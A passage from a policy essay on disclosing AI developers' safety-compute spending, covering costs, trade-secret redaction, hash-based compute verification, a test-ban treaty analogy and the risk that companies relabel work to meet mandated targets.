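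Running the comparison on smaller models would take less compute. Using the same data and models with a tenth and a twentieth of Heron's weights, it would take roughly 0.9 million GPU-hours, or $1.8 million. The results would be less direct evidence about the full model and may well overstate its capability loss, because smaller models lost more from the same safety data in the experiments described earlier. Testing at two sizes would give some idea of how the loss changes with model size. A developer could use small runs for ordinary releases and reserve full-scale runs for a major change of method.

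Trade secrets are harder to deal with. The table reveals that Heron's developer spent 2.8 million GPU-hours on its final reinforcement learning run, which would be useful to a rival. Publishing ranges, such as "Safety took 1 to 3 per cent of R&D compute", removes most of the problem and still tells the public enough. The exact figures can go to a regulator in confidence, as those required by the EU already do, and the auditor can state publicly that the ranges match them. California's law similarly lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years.

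Technical methods could reduce the exposure further. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes devices on a data centre's network that record evidence of what ran there. The company keeps the evidence and gives the verifier only signed hashes of it. Later the verifier picks a random sample, and the company loads those records into a secure environment that outputs only an agreed summary. Because the verifier already has the hashes, the company can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier wants. This would work well for checking the amount of compute, but somebody would still have to judge what each job was for.

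Such methods have limits. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each additional measure of assurance about AI may expose something valuable. It compares this to the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections gave assurance but also opportunities to spy, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. The article's example for AI is an agreement between the United States and China. A company reporting to its own government's regulator has less to fear, so the objection is weaker here, though leaks do happen.

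A related worry is that disclosure helps competitors improve, but most of Heron's report would be of little use to a rival. Anyone can find out that Heron refuses biology questions by asking it some. If the report did help another company make its model safer with less loss of capability, the public would benefit, though Heron's shareholders might not. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives a weaker reply, that companies used to publish far more. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how compute, data and model design affect capability, but far less money depended on secrecy then.

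The objection I find most persuasive is that a published number becomes a target. If a government required companies to spend 2 per cent of R&D compute on safety, Heron's developer could comply immediately by reclassifying its dual-purpose tests as safety work, which would raise the share from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent. Dean and Larsen expect classifications to drift this way even without deliberate deception, and they want companies to state explicitly that they aren't misclassifying work or moving it outside.

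When a company changes an accounting rule, it recalculates its earlier figures under the new one so that readers can see how much of the change is real. Companies could do the same with safety figures and always report dual-purpose work on its own line. Governments could also require the report without setting a minimum share, which would remove the main reason to relabel. Some relabelling would surely continue, because companies would still want to look good.
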